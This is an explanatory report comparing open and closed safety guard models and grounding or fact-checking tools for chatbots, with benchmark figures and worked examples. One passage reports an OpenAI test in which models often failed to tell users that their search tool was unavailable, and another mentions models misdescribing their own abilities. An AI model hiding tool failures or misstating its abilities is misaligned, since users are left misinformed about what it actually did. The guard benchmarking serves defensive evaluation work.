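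In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), Nvidia reports an F1 of 85% for its guard, one of the newer ones, on both XSTest and WildGuard prompts. The much older WildGuard model scored higher on both in Choi and colleagues' tests. The two teams may have used different settings, but newer guards don't always score higher.

### One classifier's labels as the truth

Open guards differ from one another about as much as they differ from the moderation APIs. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper, tested 14 open guards on 79,331 examples and found recall ranging from 16% to 84%. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's recall and precision figures.

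| Guard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, counting "controversial" as unsafe | 84% | 46% |
| WildGuard 7B | 74% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, counting "controversial" as safe | 47% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% |

Qwen3Guard had the highest recall of the 14, but it also wrongly flagged almost half of the safe examples. It ranked first only because the team counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. If the team had counted that label as safe, Qwen3Guard would have ranked tenth.

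Strictness doesn't fully explain the difference, though. At the same 7% false positive rate, Qwen3Guard caught nearly twice as much as gpt-oss-safeguard. The paper's confusion matrix implies that gpt-oss-safeguard's false positive rate was actually about 21%, which would make Qwen3Guard's advantage larger.

The labels are the study's main weakness. About 85% of the examples, including every safe one, come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text that Google's Perspective API had scored for toxicity. Harsh and colleagues called an example unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. The unsafe share of the whole test set would have been 91% with a cutoff of 0.3 and only about 24% with a cutoff of 0.7. So for most of the test, "recall" means agreement with Perspective, another automatic classifier, whose F1 averaged only 32.3% on six public sets of prompts in Choi and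 colleagues' tests.

The scores also averaged each prompt with the text that followed it, but the team tested guards only on the prompts, so a label may depend partly on text the guard never received.

Harsh and colleagues conclude that some widely used guards are dangerously permissive, missing up to 75% of harmful content. That conclusion applies better to a forum that wants to remove crude comments than to a chatbot. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which consist of harmful requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83%, compared with 20% on RealToxicityPrompts. Qwen3Guard caught everything in HarmBench but only 55% of StrongREJECT, where WildGuard and four other guards caught everything. Filtering left only 103 prompts in HarmBench and 154 in StrongREJECT, but a 45-point gap is too large to attribute to sample size.

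gpt-oss-safeguard did worse on BeaverTails, the remaining source, where it caught 36% of the examples. People labeled this set, which makes the result harder to dismiss. However, BeaverTails was designed to judge questions together with their answers, so a harmless question with a harmful answer would look like a miss if only the question were tested.

### Similar accuracy, opposite errors

Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can suit very different services. *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark by Hu, tested open general-purpose models, dedicated guards and two OpenAI models on the same set of about 1,400 items, drawn from seven public datasets.

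| Model | Accuracy | Safe items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (open) | 86.4% | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 85.6% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (closed) | 84.7% | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Qwen, the open model, flagged about twice as many safe items as GPT-5.4 mini but missed fewer than half as many harmful ones. An operator who mainly wants to avoid annoying users would choose GPT-5.4 mini, while one running a service for children would probably choose Qwen. A ranking by accuracy is little help in making this choice. Qwen's figures are approximate because Hu ran it at different numerical precisions on different test sets.

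The dedicated guards in Hu's test raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content outside the categories in their documentation. The moderation APIs had the same problem with finance and law, so it affects both open and closed guards.

Language is another source of disagreement, but these studies offer little evidence on it. Choi, Harsh and their colleagues tested only English. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but on general knowledge, not moderation. Nvidia reports F1 scores for Nemotron 3.5 from 71% to 97% across its multilingual prompt tests, but those tests differ in subject as well as language, so language can't explain the whole spread. Still, a ranking based on English tests is a poor guide to which guard would work best in another language, such as Thai.

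### General-purpose models as moderators

Open models look stronger when general-purpose open and closed models are given the same written rule. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight and four proprietary models on 3,306 English text posts from Bluesky, a social network. They gave each model the network's one-sentence definition of rudeness, intolerance or threats and asked for a yes or no.

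| | Open-weight models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts caught | 81–97% | 72–98% |
| Harmless posts allowed | 91–100% | 93–99% |

The open-weight models included gpt-oss-20b, and the proprietary ones included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model was best on all three rules. Each open model can run on a single consumer graphics card, so a small community could moderate its posts without sending them to a company.

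The labels aren't precise enough to separate models only a few points apart. On rudeness, the models agreed with human moderators on 84% to 91% of posts, and the humans agreed with one another on 83% to 92%.

Chou and colleagues treated missing answers differently for proprietary and open models. Microsoft's content filter blocked many posts before the proprietary models could judge them, including 255 for GPT-5 and 324 for GPT-4o in the test on threats. The team counted each block as a "yes", so some of the proprietary results reflect Microsoft's filter rather than the models. When an open model used up its 10,000-token limit without reaching a verdict, as gpt-oss-20b did on 60 posts, the team excluded the post. This slightly inflates the open models' scores, since a live service would still have to decide whether to show the post.

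The study tested general-purpose models from 2025 or earlier on public posts, which differ from conversations with a chatbot. It shows that open models can apply a short rule about as well as closed ones could at the time, but it doesn't compare production safeguards.

### Moderation APIs and the classifiers inside chatbots

The closest comparison of open and closed guard models comes from OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, which also tests the internal safety reasoner OpenAI uses in its own safeguards. The first column of scores comes from a private OpenAI test that applies several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right on all of them.

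| Model | All policies right | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety reasoner (closed) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (open) | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (open) | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5 with thinking (closed) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The internal model leads clearly on the private test and slightly on ToxicChat. On the 2022 set, it and the open guards are level. The all-or-nothing scoring makes the models look less accurate and further apart than they are on a single policy. For example, if there were five policies and errors on each were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean getting each policy right about 86% of the time, and 52.2% would mean about 88%.

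Training for the task also mattered more than size. The 20-billion-parameter guard slightly outscored GPT-5 on the private test, and both guards scored far higher than the general-purpose gpt-oss models they came from. But OpenAI wrote the policies, supplied the correct labels and trained the guards for this kind of work, so an operator with very different rules might not see the same advantage. The results also date from October 2025.

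A moderation API may fall far short of its maker's internal tools. On ToxicChat, OpenAI's API had an F1 of 25.4% in Choi and colleagues' tests, while OpenAI reports 81.3% for its safety reasoner. The API may have been an old version, and the two teams may have prepared the data differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 56 points. WildGuard, at 70.7%, is far ahead of the API and about 11 points behind the safety reasoner. Using the API as a stand-in for ChatGPT's safeguards would therefore make WildGuard appear to be ahead of them.

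This gap makes sense because OpenAI has used small classifiers like those in the API as only the first stage of its cascade. Beating the API is therefore more like beating that first stage than beating the whole system.

These studies don't test the classifiers that guard Claude and Gemini. Chou and colleagues used Gemini as a moderator, and Choi and colleagues used Claude and Gemini to label data, but both used the main models. Results for those classifiers could favor either side, since an open guard might beat one of them on hate speech or fraud. Most of the public test sets cover toxicity, everyday crime and professional misconduct, so they would also be a poor test of the companies' best-documented classifiers, which target biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

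## How do commercial chatbots ground and correct their answers?

To improve accuracy, chatbot companies give their models web search, train them to admit uncertainty and let them reason for longer. They also sell developers separate tools that compare an answer with its sources. Those tools are much better documented than anything similar inside ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

| Feature | Where it runs | What it does |
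|---|---|---|
| Web search with citations | Consumer chatbots and developer APIs | Finds pages and links claims to them |
| Gemini's double-check | Consumer chatbot, at the user's request | Compares a finished answer with search results |
| Training to admit uncertainty | The model itself, so both | Makes the model readier to say it doesn't know |
| Longer reasoning | Consumer chatbots and developer APIs | Gives the model more time before it answers |
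| Anthropic's Citations | Developer API | Links sentences to passages in supplied documents |
| Google's grounding check | Developer service | Scores how well supplied facts support an answer |
| Microsoft's groundedness detection | Developer service | Flags unsupported text and can rewrite it |
| Amazon's contextual grounding check | Developer service | Blocks answers that score too low |
| Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks | Developer service | Tests answers against rules written in logic |

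The developer services date from 2024 and 2025, and the companies may have changed some details since then.

### Web search with citations

OpenAI added search with linked sources to ChatGPT in October 2024, and Anthropic added it to Claude in March 2025. Gemini uses Google Search. All three work in broadly the same way. Unless the user has asked for a search, the model decides whether the question needs one. It then writes the queries, reads extracts from the results, and writes an answer with links beside some of its claims.

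This can go wrong at every step. The model may answer from memory when it should have searched, choose an unreliable page, misread a good one, or cite a page that doesn't support its claim. The reader can't tell without opening the page, and Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

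Current models are good at finding information. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. But BrowseComp grades only the final answer, so a model can score well with poor citations.

Search tools sometimes fail, and the model should then tell the user. OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally need a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. The test omitted a standing instruction that all of OpenAI's own apps include and that is meant to prevent such misreporting, so the problem should be less common in ChatGPT than in the test.

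### Gemini's double-check

In September 2023, Google gave Bard, now called Gemini, the closest thing to a fact-checker that a leading consumer chatbot is known to have had. Users could click a button to run Google searches on the statements in a finished answer. The feature highlighted a statement in green if Google found similar content, and in orange if it found different content or nothing relevant. It is unclear whether the current Gemini app still has the feature.

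The double-check only flagged statements and left the user to decide what to do about them. It looked for similar text, so a popular myth could be marked green. It also checked the answer after it was written, so the pages it linked to were not necessarily ones the model had used.

### Slower reasoning for harder questions

ChatGPT got an automatic router with GPT-5 in August 2025. It sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned first. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced more direct user controls, including a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers set how much thought goes into each response and a Think button for free users.

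The best public evidence on reasoning and accuracy in ChatGPT is more than a year old. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 era, compares the factuality of four models in ordinary conversations with web access.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
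| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The thinking version of GPT-5 made major errors less than half as often as the fast version and made more correct claims per answer. Reasoning before answering can't be the whole explanation, because o3 also does this and was no more reliable than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. OpenAI's training presumably accounts for much of the improvement.

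More recent figures are harder to interpret. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 68% fewer answers containing a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant. The comparison is between a retuned new model and an older fast one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the retuning or of extra reasoning.

### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

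Language models guess partly because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then guessing earns p points on average and admitting ignorance earns none. The model should always guess. If a wrong answer costs k points, guessing earns

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75% sure.

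OpenAI researchers argued in September 2025 that ordinary accuracy tests encourage false answers. A developer can counter this in training by penalizing confident mistakes more than admissions of ignorance. The resulting behavior is part of the model, so it affects both the chatbot and the API, though a system prompt may strengthen or weaken it.

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm, has a benchmark that measures the habit directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. A separate figure, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, measures guessing:

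guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest.

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | 55% |
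| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the Gemini figures are from the firm's results page for the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The firm published the Claude figure in October.

Guessing rates vary widely between models, but a low rate doesn't make a model the best source of facts. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its guessing rate is 50%. Another gets 20 right and 4 wrong, and declines 76. Its guessing rate is only 5%, but it leaves most questions unanswered, and 17% of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 11% for the first model. In the real test, LFM3-1.7B, which is very small if its name reflects its size, had a guessing rate of only 8%.

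Claude Fable 5.2 shows the same thing from the other end. It has the benchmark's best main score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Since the main score is right answers minus wrong ones, about 12% of its answers must have been wrong. That is a guessing rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Fable 5.2 leads because it knows so much, so it has fewer occasions to guess. (Artificial Analysis tested it with its fallback on, so another Claude model may have answered some of the questions.)

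OpenAI's models guess much less than they did earlier this year. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in the guessing rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The rate rose to 59% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of that increase may come from a change to the test in October, when Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Some of it may be real, though, because the change should affect accuracy more than the guessing rate, which excludes correct answers.

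The benchmark tests knowledge stored in the model, so these rates don't reflect its search tools. ChatGPT can look up many of the facts that GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't know, so its users should get fewer wrong answers. But a model still needs some stored knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, where a model needs to know that this stands for Model Context Protocol before it can search for the right thing. A model that tends to guess might also skip a search it needs, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

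### ChatGPT conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tests Astra's factuality on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It removes identifying details, has the new model answer, and measures how often the answer contains any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The second rate can fall without much change in the first, because a model could avoid the old error and make a new one.

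Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat errors that had been flagged. The improvement was largest at the lowest reasoning settings, which matters for people who want quick answers.

The error rates in this test are much higher than in ordinary use because it includes only cases where an earlier model appears to have failed. Aigazine reports OpenAI's results for an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. About 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, and 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error. The second figure is higher because an answer contains many claims. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims would have a 9.6% chance of containing an error.

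Even figures for ordinary use depend heavily on the method. In the older test above, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 1.1% in the later one, yet the share of its answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. It was the same model, so OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the model's settings.

As with OpenAI's jailbreak prompts, cases chosen from past failures favor newer models. Suppose two models each get 5% of questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a set made only of the first model's mistakes, the second would still get about 5% wrong, while the first would get far more wrong. OpenAI says the flagged conversations came from users of its "prior models". If those models included GPT-5.6 Sol, the selection could explain part of Astra's lead. Users also flag only the mistakes they notice, so the test probably has too few plausible-sounding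 errors, such as a slightly wrong date.

OpenAI still uses the test, which appears in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, both from October 2026.

Astra's score on an "internal hallucination benchmark" got more attention at launch. OpenAI's post listed it as 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company changed these scores to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card had "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The benchmark probably doesn't measure factual accuracy in general. OpenAI lists it under alignment, and the ratio of the two original scores matches the result of a test described separately in the post, in which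 Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own abilities. The 4.2% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of ChatGPT's answers that are wrong.

### How journalists rated news answers

Outsiders have tested the finished chatbots on news, where both the facts and the citations matter. The largest such audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, carried out with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, but not Claude.

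According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of the four assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, while 20% had major accuracy problems such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. If the four assistants supplied equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

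A companion toolkit from the EBU sorts the sourcing failures into types, including made-up sources or links, false claims about whether a source is available, and crediting a news agency's story to the wrong outlet. A tool that only checks whether a link works would catch the first type but miss the third.

The audit found that Gemini was the worst of the four assistants at sourcing in 2025. As of late 2026, Google's models guess far less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Google may also have improved Gemini's citations since the audit, but the low guessing rate isn't evidence of that, because a model that rarely guesses can still attach the wrong link to a correct answer.

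The 45% also isn't a general error rate for chatbots, because the questions were about news and current affairs, where facts change quickly and the answer often isn't in the model's training data. The journalists also counted problems that are not factual errors, such as missing sources. Their employers have an obvious interest in how assistants handle journalism, though an invented link is an error regardless of that interest.

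The assistants have probably improved. The EBU's 2025 study found progress since a smaller BBC study earlier that year, and all the models have changed since the EBU tested them. But the EBU does not seem to have published a 2026 edition. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows the EBU still citing the 2025 results in July, so there is no comparable figure for today's chatbots.

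### Grounding tools for developers

The developer services do a narrower job than a fact-checker. The developer supplies the documents, and the tool checks the answer only against those.

Anthropic's Citations, released in January 2025, adds citations while Claude is writing its answer. The API splits the supplied documents into short passages, usually sentences, and Claude's answer includes pointers to the passages it relied on. The software extracts the quoted text from the document itself, so Claude can't invent a quotation or cite a passage that doesn't exist. Claude can still misinterpret a real passage, and the feature has no second model to catch this.

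Google's grounding check compares a finished answer with a list of facts, scores the answer from 0 to 1, and lists the facts that support each claim. A claim that is only partly right counts as unsupported, such as one that gives a clinic's opening hours as 8 to 5 when the source document lists them as 9 to 5. Google designed the check to take less than half a second, so a developer could run it on every answer before showing it to the user.

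Amazon's contextual grounding check scores each answer on whether the source supports it and whether it addresses the question. The developer sets a minimum for each score, and the service blocks answers that fall below either minimum. Amazon said at launch that the check filtered out more than 75% of hallucinated responses in summaries and document-based answers. That figure measures recall and came without a false positive rate. Amazon's documentation listed chatbot conversations as an unsupported use, which limits the check's value as a template for a ChatGPT-style layer.

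Microsoft went further and added correction in September 2024, as a preview. Its groundedness detection works in up to three steps, depending on the options the developer turns on:

1. Detect. The developer sends the draft answer and the source documents, and the service returns the passages that the documents don't support.
2. Explain. A language model gives a reason for each flagged passage. This takes longer, so developers can skip it when speed matters.
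3. Rewrite. A language model compares the flagged sentence with the documents and changes it to match them. If the documents contain nothing related, it may delete the sentence.

Suppose a clinic's information sheet gives its hours as Monday to Friday, 9 to 5, and the chatbot drafts "We are open every day from 9 to 5. Parking is free." The first sentence conflicts with the sheet, so the service should change "every day" to "Monday to Friday". The sheet doesn't mention parking, so the service may delete the second sentence, even if parking is free. If the clinic has changed its hours without updating the sheet, the corrected answer will be grounded in the sheet but still wrong.

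Microsoft presented the feature as a way to align answers with documents, not as a guarantee of accuracy. The rewriting model can also make mistakes, so a careful developer would run the detector again on the new text.

### Turning a policy into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, generally available since August 2025, use mathematical logic for the final decision. They suit answers that follow from fixed rules, such as who qualifies for a refund.

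The developer first uploads a policy in ordinary language. A language model extracts variables and rules from it, and the developer reviews and tests them. A shop's policy that customers may return goods within 30 days if they have a receipt might become

refund allowed ⇔ (days since purchase ≤ 30) AND (has receipt)

Language models translate the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into the same variables. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true, then checks them against the rules.

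Say a customer writes that she bought a lamp 40 days ago and has the receipt, and the chatbot replies that she can have a refund. The translation sets the days to 40, the receipt to true and the refund to allowed. These values contradict the rule, so the service reports the answer as invalid and identifies the rule. If she had written "10 days ago" without mentioning a receipt, the answer could be true or false, and the service would report that it holds only under some conditions. The chatbot could then ask about the receipt.

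The solver applies rules exactly, but the translation can be wrong. If the language model left out an exception for faulty goods when translating the policy, the solver would reject correct answers about those goods every time. Vague wording is another problem, since "last month" could mean 5 days ago or 50. Amazon deals with this by producing several translations and reporting the case as ambiguous if they disagree too much. Amazon has advertised verification accuracy of up to 99%, but this is a best case and depends on how well the developer has checked the rules.

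The service reports its findings but doesn't block anything. The developer's software then has to show the answer, ask the customer for more information, or send the findings back to the chatbot for a rewrite. This wouldn't help with a question about yesterday's election, because no set of rules can settle it.

### Do the chatbots have a hidden fact-checker?

It isn't publicly known whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs a separate fact-checking model on ordinary answers. OpenAI describes its monitors for misuse and misalignment in some detail, but the Astra card's discussion of hallucinations covers only how the model performs on the flagged conversations. That omission is weak evidence that no checker exists, since the companies keep so much of their systems private.

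OpenAI graded GPT-5.2's answers with an AI model that had web access, and it could in principle use the same kind of grader to check answers for users. The obstacles are probably cost and delay, since checking every claim in an answer could take several searches.

A reasoning model can also check its own facts before it starts the visible answer. From outside, this would look the same as a hidden second model checking them. Even a very low error rate wouldn't show that a chatbot uses a second model, because better training or more searching could also produce it.

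## Can open tools check and correct answers as well?

Developers can build a separate fact-checker for an open-weight model from downloadable parts, whether or not ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have one. The best open checkers come within a few points of closed models at deciding whether a source supports a claim. Correction is harder because false alarms can make the software delete or spoil good sentences.

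### One answer, four claims

The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. Retrieve. The software searches a document collection or the web for relevant passages.
2. Split. A language model or a set of rules divides the draft answer into claims, each a single factual statement.
3. Test. A checker compares each claim with the passages and decides whether they support it.
4. Act. The software keeps the supported claims and rewrites or removes the others. If too little is left, the chatbot declines to answer.

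In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot about Millbrook Bridge, and its search finds one passage on the town's website: "Millbrook Bridge opened in 1931. It is 212 meters long and carries two lanes of traffic." The chatbot drafts this answer: "Millbrook Bridge opened in 1931 and carries two lanes of traffic. It is 221 meters long, and Anna Field designed it." The website's date is a typing error. The bridge opened in 1913, and Field did design it.

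| Claim | Does the passage support it? | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries two lanes of traffic | Yes | Keep | A true claim stays |
| It is 221 meters long | No, the passage gives 212 | Rewrite | A false claim becomes true |
| Anna Field designed it | No, the passage doesn't mention a designer | Remove | A true claim disappears |
| It opened in 1931 | Yes | Keep | A false claim stays |

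Every step worked as intended, yet the final answer has the wrong date and has lost a correct fact. A second search might have found the designer. If the user had asked only who designed the bridge, nothing would be left of the answer, and the chatbot should say it couldn't find out.

Many checkers would return the same verdict for the length and the designer. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims that contradict a document from claims that go beyond it, but its checker gives both the same label. The software needs another model to decide whether to rewrite or remove a claim. When the final answer is bad, developers also need to know which step failed. *Factcheck-Bench* (2024), an early framework for checking and correcting answers, has labels for the intermediate steps as well as the final verdict.

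### How the open checkers work

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a family of small checkers that many later projects use or imitate. A MiniCheck model takes a document and a sentence and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. The sentence counts as supported if it scores above 0.5 on at least one document. This check is a form of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another.

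Such a model needs training examples with subtle errors. For each fact in a claim, the developers had GPT-4 write two sentences that support the fact only when taken together. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all these pairs. Leaving out one sentence gave a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. The developers also built examples from real documents. A model with 770 million parameters, trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, scored 74.7% on about 13,000 claims, just below GPT-4's 75.3%. Checking the claims cost $0.24 in computing time with the small model and $107 with GPT-4.

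The price matters because one answer can need many checks. In *MiniCheck*'s example, biographies of 110 to 150 words each contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing every fact in one biography with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks.

The best-known successor is Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Its developer, Bespoke Labs, says the model can respond in about 200 milliseconds on a modern GPU. The company released the weights for non-commercial use only, so a business can't simply download the model and add it to a paid chatbot.

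Vectara's open model, HHEM-2.1-Open, also judges entailment. *RAGognizer* (2026) says the model is based on FLAN-T5-base, a small language model from Google, and judges whole responses. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes HHEM 2.1 as combining entailment scores with simple rules. Vectara has used HHEM since 2023 to rank language models by how often they add unsupported claims. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, the company says it built FaithJudge because of the limitations of existing detectors. FaithJudge gives a general language model human-labeled examples of errors to guide its judgment.

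*LettuceDetect* (2025) uses a small classifier built on ModernBERT, which reads the question, the sources and the answer, and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. In the bridge example, it should highlight only "221" and "Anna Field". This removes the splitting step and shows an editor where to cut, though it doesn't supply the right number. The MIT license allows commercial use. According to *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026), LettuceDetect now supports seven languages and has versions built on smaller models. That project also trained versions for Icelandic and Danish.

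Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, can check grounding as well as harm. In groundedness mode, it is prompted to judge whether the answer goes beyond the source. Bergeron and colleagues note that version 3.3 can reason before answering yes or no. *Granite Guardian* (2024) reports that an earlier version had an average AUC of 0.854 on nine datasets, compared with 0.873 for a version of MiniCheck. AUC is the chance that a checker scores a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. An operator who already runs Granite Guardian for harmful content would therefore lose little by using it for grounding too.

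These checkers all need someone to supply the source, but search-based checkers find their own evidence. FActScore, from 2023, splits a long answer into small facts and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. SAFE, from 2024, does something similar with web searches. Researchers built both to grade models, not to correct answers while users wait. A recent successor, DeepFactEval, checks claims in the long reports that research agents write. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that it is 83.4% accurate, 24.9 points above the best traditional fact-checker tested. The team that built the checker also built the benchmark, which may favor it, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

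### Does splitting help?

*MiniCheck* found no consistent benefit from splitting sentences into single facts before checking them. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points but roughly doubled its cost, and it lowered the best MiniCheck model's score by 1.4 points. One likely reason is that a sentence passes only if all its facts pass. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of true facts and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence with four facts has an 81% chance of passing.

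Splitting seems more useful for long summaries. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial system that asks several models about each part of a claim. On summaries of news articles, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its models caught 21 when asked about each summary as a whole. Reading one sentence at a time often revealed a single incorrect detail, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped.

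Splitting claims better may also help. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) trained an open 8-billion-parameter model to do this and used Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B to check the pieces. The trained model gave better results than the other splitters tested, but average balanced accuracy was still only 71.4%.

### Open and closed checkers on the same claims

The main shared test is LLM-AggreFact, which now has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets with human labels. It measures balanced accuracy:

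balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims caught) / 2

Random guessing would score 50%. The table combines leaderboard scores that Hobbs and Hinson cited in November 2026 with older ones cited by Bergeron and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-32B themselves.

| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Closed, combines three models | 79.5% |
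| Nimble v4 max (27B) | Specialized, from Bespoke Labs | 79.5% |
| Clef (27B) | Specialized, from Cloudflare | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 (27B) | Specialized, from Perplexity | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open-weight, general-purpose | 77.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Open-weight, specialized | 77.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed, general-purpose | 77.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | Open-weight, specialized | 76.5% |
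| GPT-4o | Closed, general-purpose | 75.9% |

Nimble, Clef and Decider have pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone may download and use them freely. The models that are definitely open still scored within about three points of the leaders. Bespoke Labs, a competitor of Vectara, reports 71.8% for Vectara's HHEM 2.1, but this may not be the open version.

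Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o are more than two years old. Hobbs and Hinson tested a newer closed model, a component of GauntletScore that they describe only as a general-purpose frontier model, on 2,992 of the claims. It scored 79.6%, about two points above Qwen3-32B's score on the full test. The sample and the full test aren't strictly comparable, and a difference this small means little, since GauntletScore's own margin of error is about one point either way. Hobbs and Hinson own shares in the company that sells GauntletScore, but they fixed its settings before the test and released its predictions.

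Checkers with similar scores can make different kinds of mistakes. On the same sample, a cheaper commercial model accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones, while the frontier model accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. If a chatbot produced 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, the cheaper model would catch about 34 of the 50 and wrongly flag 100 supported claims. The frontier model would catch 40 and wrongly flag 193. If the software deleted every claim the frontier model flagged, it would remove nearly five supported claims for each unsupported one.

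The labels also have errors. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples, together about 16% of the sample. After they corrected or removed these examples, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers.

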